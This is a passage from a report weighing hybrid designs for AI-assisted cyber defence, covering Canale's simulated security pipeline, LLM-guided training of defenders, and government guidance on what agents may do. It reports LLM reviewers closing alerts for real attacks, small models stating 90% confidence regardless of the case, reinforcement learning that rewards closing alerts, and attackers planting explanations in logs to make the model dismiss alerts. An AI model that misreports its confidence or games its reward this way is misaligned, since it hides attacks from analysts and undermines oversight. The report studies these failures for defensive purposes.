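The most detailed test of a hybrid design is a simulation by a single researcher. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) describes a simulated company, based on Google's published descriptions of its own infrastructure, with 200 employees, 343 devices and about 415,000 log records a day. Canale added 26 types of attack, along with harmless activity that looked suspicious, such as engineers using emergency access during a real outage.

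Fixed software does the detecting. Rules and measures of normal behaviour produce signals, and a formula combines the signals about each person, device or program into a risk score *r* between 0 and 1. Each new signal with weight *w* changes the score to

1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *w*).

Two signals with a weight of 0.5 each therefore give a score of 0.75, enough to trigger an alert. The weight is *w* = *s*/(1 + *f*/10), where *s* is the signal's strength and *f* is how many times a day its rule fires. A signal of strength 0.9 has a weight of 0.82 if its rule fires once a day but only 0.09 if it fires 90 times, so noisy rules count for little. In the best version, part of each signal's weight also spreads to linked accounts and devices.

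Canale first let a language model review every alert from a simpler version without these links and close any alert it classified as harmless. The company suffered 73 attacks in the scored part of a two-day run, and the fixed software detected 39 of them.

| Reviewer | Detected attacks lost, of 39 | False positives a day |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 0 | 32.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 17 | 2.7 |
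| Gemini 4 | 12 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with limits on closing alerts | 11 | 7.3 |
| Gemini 4 with tools for investigating | 9 | 9.3 |

Without limits or tools, the models removed about 90% of the false positives but also closed every alert about 31% to 44% of the detected attacks. They drew the wrong conclusions from real records, and no answer cited a record that didn't exist. A repeat of the test gave the same verdict on all 169 alerts. Software that checks whether cited evidence exists, as Microsoft's does, would not have caught these mistakes.

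Canale then built a pipeline in which fixed rules determine what the model may close. Rare and severe signals, and any alert with a risk score of 0.9 or more, go straight to analysts. The model reviews the other alerts and can close one only if it reports at least 90% confidence. Over three simulated periods, the fixed software found 127 of 209 attacks (61%) with 17.8 false positives a day. Gemini 4 cut the false positives to 5.8 a day without losing any of the 127 attacks.

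Analysts would have received an alert for 102 of the 127 attacks whatever the model did, so the model's decisions affected the outcome of only 25. It lost none of those 25, which by the 3/*n* rule from the previous section is compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 12%. When Canale ran three fresh worlds after fixing the design, the model lost four attacks, and the share that reached analysts was 57%.

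The model's perfect record on the first three worlds was also partly due to duplicate alerts. Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that showed part of a real attack, but each of those attacks had at least one other alert that stayed open. Spreading risk to linked accounts and devices produced many of these duplicates. They kept the model's errors from hiding an attack, but they also gave analysts several files to read for each one.

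### How much the limits contributed

Canale tested the parts of the design separately, and better detection did more than the fixed policy to make the reviewer safe. In the one world that allows a direct comparison, Gemini 4 kept 37% of all attacks when it reviewed alerts from the simpler detector and 67% in the full pipeline, with 3.3 false positives a day in both cases. With the better alerts and no limits on what it could close, Gemini 4 lost only about four of the 127 attacks. Adding the limits prevented those losses but produced 2.5 more false positives a day.

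The limits matter more when the model is worse. Canale put several models in the same role, including a small 4-billion-parameter model that can run on a company's own computers.

| Model | Attacks lost, of the 25 it decided | False positives a day |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 | 0 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1 | 11.1 |
| Small model, one round of training on labelled alerts | 15 | 2.2 |
| Small model, one round plus reinforcement learning | 4 | 7.5 |
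| Small model, two rounds of training on labelled alerts | 0 | 10.2 |

Even the worst possible model could have lost only 25 of the 127 attacks, or 20%. Advocates of bounded software ask for this sort of limit because it applies to any model. But losses within that limit ranged from none to 15, so an owner who changed models would still have to test the new one.

One of the limits failed because it depended on the confidence that the model itself reported. The small models reported 90% confidence with every answer because their training examples always had that number. Every answer therefore met the confidence requirement for closing an alert, which left only the rule about risk scores as protection.

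Reinforcement learning could also make the small model worse at handling unfamiliar attacks. When Canale left ten attack types out of the small model's training, the model wrongly closed 36% of the alerts about those types that it saw in testing. After reinforcement learning, it wrongly closed between 43% and 86% in six runs. The scoring may explain the increase. A model scored 1 point for closing a false alarm and lost 1 for closing a real attack. Sending an alert to a person scored half a point if the attack was real and nothing if it wasn't. If *p* is the probability of a real attack, closing the alert scores 1 − 2*p* on average and sending it on scores 0.5*p*, so closing scores higher whenever *p* is below 40%, a threshold few security managers would choose. Canale treats this explanation as a hypothesis, because a larger penalty for closing attacks gave mixed results.

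Attackers can also cause the model to close alerts by putting plausible explanations in text it reads. Fixed limits reduce this risk but do not remove it.

### Speed against completeness

Canale also simulated containment, using the earlier two-day run in which the model reviewed every alert. In one version, a person reviewed each alert. In another, the system immediately isolated the machine or account if the model classified the alert as malicious with at least 80% confidence, closed alerts the model classified as harmless, and sent the rest to a person.

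| | Person reviews every alert | Model acts automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to containment | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Human reviews a day | 76 | 6 |

Automatic containment was about three times as fast but stopped only about half as many attacks. Leaving wrongful actions aside, it does more good only if containing an attack after nine minutes is worth nearly twice as much as containing it after 29 minutes. That could plausibly be true for ransomware that spreads within the hour, but not for an intruder who plans to stay for months.

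Much of the difference probably comes from the model's power to close alerts, because a closed alert never reaches a person. An owner could let the model isolate machines quickly but send every other alert to a person. This might keep most of the speed without dismissing real attacks, but analysts would have far more alerts to read. Canale didn't test this design, and the recommended pipeline doesn't contain any threats automatically.

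The system took 16 automatic actions a day, two of them wrong, such as isolating an engineer who was dealing with a real outage. Raising the required confidence to 95% reduced this to 14 actions a day, 1.3 of them wrong. With 14 of 16 actions right, the threshold rule allows containment if a mistake does less than seven times the harm that a right action prevents. But the simulated company suffered about 49 attacks a day, far more than a real company with 200 employees would. If attacks were a hundred times rarer and harmless activity stayed the same, the system would still take about two wrong actions a day but only about one right action a week, so about 7% of its actions would be right.

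Other features of the simulation also favour the designs. Every system kept complete logs, and the software could always link a person to their devices and accounts. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where neither was true, Canale's pipelines found the planned test attacks only once while staying within 100 false positives a day. In the simulation, with a limit of ten false positives a day, one pipeline's recall fell from 62% to 32% when the people and traffic were multiplied by ten. Canale also designed the architecture being tested, though the results include many of its failures and the code is public.

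### The agent trains a policy and then leaves

Using a language model only as a teacher during training keeps its delays, refusals and supplier updates from affecting the live defence. Martinez, Satyam and colleagues (2026) did this in *Ask the Expert*, where they used reinforcement learning to train defenders for the 13-machine networks of the first two CAGE Challenges. Whenever an intruder spread to a new machine during training, ordinary software recorded the situation. The software periodically sent up to 20 recent failures to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which recommended an action for each affected machine, such as analysing it, removing a malicious process or restoring it.

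The model never chose the defender's actions. If the defender happened to take a recommended action in one of these situations, its reward rose from *r* to

*r* + 0.01 × *w*,

where *w* is 1 for the model's main recommendation and less for related actions. Bad advice could therefore add no more than 0.01 to any one reward. After training, Martinez and colleagues discarded the model, and the finished defender ran as an ordinary trained policy.

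The table gives the final scores, where zero is perfect. One attacker heads directly for the most important server and the other explores the network first. "Hand-designed bonus" is the best result from a standard method that rewards the defender for reducing a calculated threat score.

| Network and attacker | No extra reward | Hand-designed bonus | Model's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE 1, direct | −25.9 | −34.4 | −22.3 |
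| CAGE 1, exploring | −27.7 | −18.0 | −9.7 |
| CAGE 2, direct | −21.5 | −24.7 | −17.9 |
| CAGE 2, exploring | −30.4 | −34.2 | −28.6 |

The defenders with a teacher finished ahead in all four cases, though the margin in the last case was small. They also learned faster. Against the direct attacker in CAGE 2, they reached −61.3 a third of the way through training, compared with −89.7 for defenders trained without extra rewards.

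Some of this improvement may not come from the language model. A fixed rule gave the full bonus for restoring any affected machine that the model's latest advice didn't mention, and Martinez and colleagues didn't test the fixed bonuses without the model. They also tested each defender only against the kind of attacker it had trained against, and adjusted the model's instructions to suit that attacker. The experiment therefore gives no evidence about how the defenders would handle unfamiliar attacks. The finished defender also has the usual weaknesses of a trained policy, including dependence on one network.

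When a language model helps train a defender, its judgement also affects how the defender acts after training ends. In *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense*, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4 to make a defender more "proactive". The model changed the score for placing a decoy from a 20-point deduction to a 20-point reward and added a penalty for doing nothing. A person can read these numbers before training starts, which is an advantage over an agent that reasons afresh each time. But if the numbers are wrong, the defender will repeat the mistake on every network where the owner installs it.

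### Whether a hybrid keeps both advantages

Supporters of hybrid designs argue that owners can get adaptability from the agent and predictability from the rules. The evidence only partly supports this. Fixed limits restricted what the agents could do, and in Canale's pipeline they capped the number of detected attacks that any model could lose. But the limits couldn't ensure that the agent made the right choices, as the four permitted but useless address blocks show.

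A limit also restricts right actions as much as wrong ones. Suppose a company lets an agent isolate no more than five machines an hour. Even a badly confused agent can isolate only 120 machines a day. But if ransomware reaches 40 machines in ten minutes, the agent needs eight hours to isolate them all. The owner could allow more isolations during an emergency, but then something has to decide what counts as an emergency. If the agent decides, a confused one would probably declare an emergency when there was none.

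The list of permitted actions also restricts adaptability. An agent might discover that the intruder in the accountant's account has registered a new phone to approve future logins. If removing a phone isn't on the list, the agent can only report it or do something cruder, such as disabling the account. Koutidis and colleagues acknowledge that their list favours containment, and that patching a flaw or reversing a settings change would need a longer list or a person's approval. Each addition makes the agent more useful, but the owner has to think through its consequences.

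The most serious problem is that an agent can't respond to attacks that the fixed rules never pass on. Canale had tuned the detection rules using 16 of the 26 attack types. The pipeline found 113 of 128 attacks of those types (88%) but only 14 of 81 attacks of the other ten (17%). Gemini 4 changed neither figure, because it could close alerts but not create them. In a design like this, even a perfect model would leave 83% of the unfamiliar attacks undetected. Dividing the work differently doesn't necessarily help. Doppalapudi and colleagues found that a language model helped much less when it only directed a trained defender than when it also chose the actions.

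This objection is strongest against designs that restrict what an agent may look at. Microsoft's agent can raise new alerts, but only after another detector has raised one. An owner could go further and let an agent search for intruders continuously but not change anything. This would take more computing and produce more false positives, and the agents that searched raw logs in the Cyber Defense Benchmark missed nearly everything.

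An agent could also fix blind spots in the rules. Canale saw that the pipeline missed certain kinds of data theft and added a measure of how much data each account normally reads. This raised the pipeline's recall over the three worlds from 61% to 69%, with slightly fewer false positives. Canale wrote the measure knowing which attacks the pipeline had missed, so the improvement doesn't show how well the pipeline would handle other new attacks. If an agent could write such measures reliably, the narrow tools would adapt between attacks and stay predictable during them. The first organisation to face a new attack method would still have to rely on a person, or let an agent act on an attack that its rules don't cover.

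## Which networks and threats favour which tool

Whether an owner should let an agent act on an attack that the rules don't cover depends a great deal on the network. Government agencies have published advice on what to delegate, which is useful evidence of what experienced people would allow, but it doesn't measure how often an agent or a narrow tool does the right thing.

### What officials would delegate

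Dave Chismon set out the main official argument for caution in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026). An attacker's questions are mostly technical, such as how to avoid detection, and the answers are easy to check. Martin, in an account of the post, explains that an exploit either works or doesn't, and that malware contacts its owner once it has infected a machine. An attacker's agent can keep trying until it gets such a signal, and most failed attempts do the attacker no harm.

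Defenders often get no such signal. If a defender blocks an address and then sees nothing unusual, the intruder may have left or switched to another account. Defenders also work on the live systems they protect, so a bad patch can cut off the staff's remote access and a bad firewall rule can stop part of the business. Chismon suggests that a board would mind a botched defence about as much as a successful attack, and concludes that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it.

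There is also much defensive work that software cannot do. *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers* (Heaton, 2026) repeats some of the NCSC's examples, such as finding the money to replace an old server and getting approval for a firewall change when nobody knows what it might break. An agent could write the request, but somebody with a budget still has to agree to it.

The argument about missing signals is strong when an intruder has a valid password and weaker in other cases. In DARPA's 2016 contest, the defending machines got a clear signal every round. A company could give its own software some of the same information by continuously checking whether it can still print labels and pay staff. The argument also applies to narrow tools, since a playbook gets no better feedback on whether isolating a machine helped. Chismon's reasons therefore support limits on all automatic containment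 more than they support narrow tools over general agents.

The NCSC suggests judging the risk of automating an action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. These tests help an owner estimate how likely a mistake is and how much harm it would do (*C* in the earlier threshold rule), but not *B*, the harm done while waiting for a person. An owner who used only these tests would give the same answer for an intruder who breaks out in 27 seconds and one who stays for a year.

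Chismon recommends starting with low-risk jobs, such as summarising threat intelligence for analysts. He regards safe autonomous defence as unsolved and warns organisations not to wait for it. Paul J and Brad A (2026) announced in *Introducing a new AI chapter in the NCSC research problem book* that the agency had added AI to its published list of open research problems in October.

Cyber agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) gave more detailed advice in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre. They tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They want a person to approve any action where a mistake would do serious damage or be hard to reverse, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records.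 They say the people who design or operate the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

This advice covers all agents, including ones that approve purchases or answer customers, so defenders have to work out how it applies to containment. They could reasonably treat isolating a laptop for an hour as low-risk, but not isolating the server that checks everybody's passwords.

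Some of the agencies' advice fits cyber defence badly. They recommend that an agent stop and consult a person whenever it is uncertain. That is safe for an agent that pays invoices, but if a defending agent stops at two in the morning, the attack continues. They also suggest having several agents approve actions of moderate importance. If two agents are each wrong 20% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong only 4% of the time. But Canale's model repeated its mistakes when it ran again, so a second copy would have approved all of them. A different model or a fixed rule would probably be a better check.

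According to CyberMaterial, the NCSC's summary of the advice adds that an agent isn't ready for live use if staff can't understand, monitor or contain what it does. A narrow tool trained for defence might fail this test more clearly than a general agent, because the general agent at least gives reasons that a person can check against the logs.

Practitioner surveys add little. TechRound reports that 64% of UK cyber leaders in a 2026 survey expected agentic AI to affect cyber defence more than anything else over the next three years. In *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) by Darktrace, which sells AI-based defence, 87% of security professionals reported seeing more AI-driven threats, and few felt ready to stop them. Neither finding shows what the respondents would let software do without approval, since a security manager could expect agents to transform the field and still refuse to let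 one disable an account.

### Cyber Shield

The British government hopes to delegate much more in the long run. In July 2026 the NCSC published plans for Cyber Shield, a national system of cooperating agents. Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* (2026) describes "red" agents that would search for weaknesses and "blue" agents that would defend against them, possibly without human involvement. The agents could make significant changes to live systems, within limits set by the systems' owners, government bodies or regulators.

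The agents would also share what they learned across organisations. If one hospital's agent worked out how a new attack operated, agents at other hospitals could look for it at once. This would not help the first victim, but it might help later ones, and attackers would get less use out of each new method.

The NCSC's plan includes automatically blocking known malicious domains across the whole country. A narrow tool can do this without a general agent, because it only requires matching addresses against a list. But if somebody put a legitimate payment service on the list by mistake, the tool would predictably cut it off for everyone.

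Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* reports that the NCSC intends to work first with government and critical infrastructure. These are among the networks where a mistaken action could do the most damage, so the plan is in tension with Chismon's advice to start with low-risk uses. The agency could still follow that advice by giving the agents only low-risk tasks on these networks at first.

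Practitioners generally like the aim but doubt that the networks are ready for it. In *UK cyber agency plans AI shield for critical networks* (Lagonsin, 2026), Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs points out that nearly a third of government IT is legacy equipment and that half of the vulnerable systems have no fully funded repair plan. He also cites a government-commissioned study which found that routers between office and industrial networks often go unpatched because neither team thinks it is responsible for them. An agent can't repair a machine that nobody knows about. Seemant Sehgal of BreachLock asks whether autonomous repair will work as well on live infrastructure as in controlled tests.

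Michael Jepson of CybaVerse, another security company, told Computer Weekly that the organisations being breached today mostly have weak passwords, poor monitoring and badly configured systems. If he is right, a company could prevent many intrusions by requiring a second proof of identity at login, and would need neither sort of tool to respond to them. Most of these critics work for companies that sell security products or services, but their point about old equipment doesn't depend on whose product a company buys.

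Krell complains that the plan has no timeline or budget, but Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure* reports that Anne Keast-Butler, director of the intelligence agency GCHQ, wants the system working within five years. The NCSC, which is part of GCHQ, can therefore consistently tell companies not to rely on defending agents now while planning to build them.

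The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports early results from two pilots, which have helped to find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in government systems. Like the AI Cyber Challenge, these results suggest that frontier models are useful for repairs before an attack. The Cabinet Office doesn't give the number of false findings or say whether the AI changed anything without approval, so the figure is little help in deciding who or what should contain an intrusion.

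### Four features of a network

What an owner should delegate depends mostly on four things: how many attacks are unfamiliar, how much harm a mistaken action does, how soon an attack causes serious harm, and whether staff can undo an action. The table's entries are rough judgements, and individual networks will differ.

| Situation | Unfamiliar attacks | Harm from a wrongful action | Time before serious harm | Undoing an action |
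|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary office, mass malware | A minority | Low for a laptop | Minutes to hours | Easy |
| Large organisation, patient state intruder | Common | High for shared servers | Weeks or months | Easy, but the intruder now knows |
| Website, flooding attack | Few that matter | Some lost customers | Seconds | Almost immediate |
| Factory or power station | Hard to estimate | Damage or injury | Seconds to months | Sometimes impossible |
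| Warship out of contact | Probably common in wartime | Depends on the mission | Seconds to days | Only if the crew know how |

### Mass malware in an ordinary office

Criminals who send the same malware to thousands of companies give security suppliers many chances to collect a sample and write a signature. The AV-Comparatives test, in which the best endpoint products stopped 99.8% of cases, is most relevant to these attacks, as is Bilge and Dumitras's finding that attacks on a flaw multiplied after disclosure. AI doesn't seem to have changed this much yet. The title of the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) sums up the agency's view of attacks by agents.

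These conditions favour narrow tools. A tool that isolates a workstation when it detects mass encryption does not need general intelligence, and if it is wrong, the user can get the machine back within minutes. In the earlier crossover model, a general agent does better on such a network only if about 40% or more of attacks are unfamiliar.

The accountant's intruder is the exception, because an agent that can check travel records has a real advantage against a stolen password. An ordinary office is also one of the safer places to let an agent act. In the earlier example, isolating a laptop was worthwhile even when the probability of an intrusion was only 5%, and customers marked about 73% of the first-entry alerts from Microsoft's agent as correct. A small company has no analyst on duty at two in the morning. If the alternative is an office manager who arrives at nine, the agent could prevent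 seven hours of damage rather than half an hour's. The case for letting an agent isolate laptops is therefore stronger in a small office than in a large company with staff on duty all night, though the small office is less able to check the agent's work.

### A patient state intruder

Intelligence services often want to stay in a network for years. In February 2024, US agencies reported that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. The group relied heavily on valid accounts and tools already installed there, so file signatures had little to match.

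This favours a general agent as an investigator. Microsoft's agent takes 28 minutes per incident, which is too slow for ransomware but quick compared with five years. An organisation also has time for a different model to repeat the work. The evidence on how well agents investigate is mixed, though, because they have done well mainly when another detector had already raised an alert.

There is much less reason to let the agent act alone when the intruder may have other ways in. An intruder who loses one machine learns that the defenders are looking and can switch to another route, perhaps one they haven't found. Reconnecting the machine is easy, but the intruder will still know. Isolating a machine too early can therefore be a mistake even when it is compromised.

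The models in the SecRespond tests found, on average, 58.8% of the routes an intruder could use to get back into a network. If an intruder had five such routes and the models had a 58.8% chance of finding each one independently, they would find all five only about 7% of the time (0.588⁵). A defender who acted on the agent's first report would usually leave the intruder with a way back in and alert them that they had been detected. It makes more sense to keep investigating quietly and then have a person close every known route at once.

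If the intruder starts destroying data, the time available to respond shrinks from months to minutes. An organisation can prepare for that with a fixed rule that isolates machines when there are signs of mass deletion, whatever the investigators are doing.

### Flooding attacks

In a distributed denial-of-service attack, thousands of machines flood a website with so much traffic that real visitors can't get through. Cloudflare reported in 2025 that it had blocked an attack that peaked at 7.3 terabits a second and delivered 37.4 terabytes in 45 seconds, too fast for any person to have taken part in the decision to block it.

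During a flood attack, Cloudflare's software samples incoming packets and looks for features that the flood's packets share and ordinary ones don't, such as an unusual combination of length and destination port. It turns the best combination into a temporary blocking rule, sends the rule to Cloudflare's servers, and removes it when the flood ends. This narrow tool does only one job, but it can block a flood that nobody has seen before, so adapting to attacks like these doesn't require a general agent.

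Floods suit this sort of tool. A mistaken block may turn away some real visitors, but it expires. The software can also measure whether traffic has fallen and whether the website is answering again, which gives it the clear signal that Chismon finds missing from most defensive work. A general agent would be too slow. Koutidis and colleagues' system took 19 to 58 seconds to propose a single action, by which time a 45-second flood could be over.

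Some floods imitate real visitors, for example by repeatedly searching a shop's catalogue. Blocking these without blocking customers takes some understanding of how people use the shop. An agent could help by studying an attack that has gone on for several minutes and suggesting a rule for the narrow tool. Somebody should test how much computing power the rule needs before deploying it, which Cloudflare failed to do in 2019.

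Attackers can flood an agent with work. The Five Eyes agencies warn of "sponge" attacks, which make an agent waste its computing power. Microsoft's agent costs about $2 per incident, so an attacker who could trigger 10,000 false incidents would cost the owner around $20,000. The greater danger is probably the delay in handling a real intrusion waiting in the same queue.

### Industrial control systems

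Industrial control systems, which security staff call operational technology (OT), are computers that run physical equipment such as pumps, furnaces and circuit breakers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) explains how OT differs from office IT in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (SP 800-82r3, 2023). Human safety comes first, followed by the physical process. Restarting a machine may be unacceptable, and operators often have to plan outages days or weeks ahead. Equipment lasts 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five in an office, so old and unpatched software is normal.

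Isolating a controller can therefore be more dangerous than leaving an intruder on it for another hour. If a controller that regulates cooling water loses its connection to a temperature sensor, the equipment may shut down safely or overheat, depending on its design. Reconnecting the controller won't repair any physical damage. If a wrongful isolation does 50 times as much harm as a right one prevents, the threshold rule requires a probability above 98% that the isolation is right. Microsoft's 99% standard for automatic containment would only just meet that requirement, and no general agent has shown anything close to it on live networks.

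Containment can be disruptive even when nobody has made an obvious mistake. In May 2021 Colonial Pipeline, which carried nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast, found ransomware on its business computers and shut down the pipeline as a precaution. The pipeline took five days to restart. A person made that decision, but the case gives some idea of what an over-cautious agent could do.

Narrow detectors have an unusual advantage in many industrial plants, where the same controller requests the same reading from the same sensor every second for years. This makes normal traffic very regular, unlike the traffic that Sommer and Paxson found too varied to learn. A tool with a list of permitted connections can flag anything else, including an unfamiliar attack, with relatively few false alarms. It will still miss an intruder who takes over an engineer's workstation and sends the kind of command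 the engineer normally sends.

In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (December 2025), cyber agencies from several countries advise against letting large language models make safety decisions in industrial systems and want people to remain responsible for safety. An agent may not be able to tell whether isolating a controller is a safety decision, because that depends on what the controller does and what state the plant is in. It is therefore safest to give the agent no role in containing threats on the industrial side.

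If engineers have confirmed that the plant can run without its connection to the office network, a narrow tool could cut that connection automatically. An agent could also investigate freely on the office side, where many intrusions begin. Operators have good reason to prepare soon, because the NCSC warned in *Cyber chief* (2026), published in November, of AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years.

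All this rests on engineering judgement and past incidents, because none of the experiments described earlier compared the two kinds of tool fairly. A fair experiment would run a general agent and a narrow tool against the same attacks on the same working equipment, and count damage to the process as well as compromised machines.

### A warship or weapon system

A ship at sea may lose its link to specialists ashore because an enemy jams it or because the crew have stopped transmitting to avoid detection. The ship's software then gets no new signatures, and the crew get no outside help. An enemy state is also likely to have saved its best unpublished exploits for a war. Adaptability would be more useful here than on almost any other network, but mistakes could also do more harm.

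A tool that wrongly isolates a computer can do more harm on a warship than in an office. An office worker can borrow another laptop while the help desk reconnects the first, but a warship carries limited spares and few people who could diagnose the fault. Its computers also depend on one another in ways that office computers don't. For example, the chilled-water system may cool the radar, so isolating a pump controller could leave the ship without radar some minutes later. The ship also can't suspend its work while the crew investigate, because it may be under attack.

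The right decision about the same machine can change within an hour. Suppose that isolating a compromised radar console at once prevents 100 units of harm. In harbour, a wrongful isolation causes 10 units, so isolation is worthwhile if the probability of compromise is above 10/110, or 9%. During a missile attack, a wrongful isolation might cause 400 units, which raises the threshold to 80%. Being cut off from help makes mistakes worse, but it also makes delegation more valuable. If nobody aboard can deal with the intrusion during the same attack and the nearest specialist is a week away, acting at once might prevent 600 units, which lowers the threshold to 40%.

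US military Directive 3000.09, in its January 2023 version, requires that autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force, and sends many new designs to senior officials for review. The directive exempts autonomous and semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities, so software that defends a ship's network doesn't have to go through that review. Commanders and the officials who approve military networks still control what runs on them. The exemption is awkward where cyber defence affects weapons, because an agent that disconnects a fire-control computer uses no force itself but can prevent the ship from using force.

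NATO researchers Alexander Kott and colleagues (2019) designed a reference architecture for software agents that defend military computers where people often can't supervise them. The agent may delete or quarantine software if necessary, but only on the computer where it runs and only under rules of engagement that people have set. Confining each agent to one computer limits the damage it can do, but doesn't protect the ship if copies on many computers make the same mistake.

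British research has concentrated on trained defenders. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), part of the Ministry of Defence, funded a simulator of a ship's propulsion and chilled-water controls. A team of defenders that could contain, clean or restore machines beat the attacker more than 95% of the time, even when it saw only three-quarters of the alerts. In a separate trial on real equipment, including a robot, a defender blocked only particular connections from suspicious machines. This is gentler than isolating the machines and probably suits a ship better. By 2024, however, the largest network that Dstl's defenders had protected had only about 20 machines. The researchers also expected that no one would trust the software unless people stayed involved.

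In the United States, a DARPA programme called CASTLE likewise set out in 2022 to train defending agents in simulated networks. These are all research projects, so they show what the researchers think a defender should be able to do, which may be more or less than commanders allow on deployed ships.

These features favour a narrow tool with a short list of gentle actions and different permissions for harbour, patrol and combat. The captain could set the permissions before the ship loses contact, just as captains already give standing orders. A physical switch would let a sailor with no security training reverse whatever the software had done. The tool would still struggle with an attack its designers hadn't thought of, and a state enemy would try to use one.

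A general agent could help with that, but only if the ship carried a model and the computers to run it, because a silent ship couldn't call a commercial service. The model would also need testing for refusals, since a ship's crew couldn't replace it during an attack as Hugging Face did. For now, the agent's most promising job is to advise the crew. If there were a few minutes to decide, a sailor who understands the radar and the battle, helped by an agent with knowledge of the malware, would probably make a better decision than either could alone.
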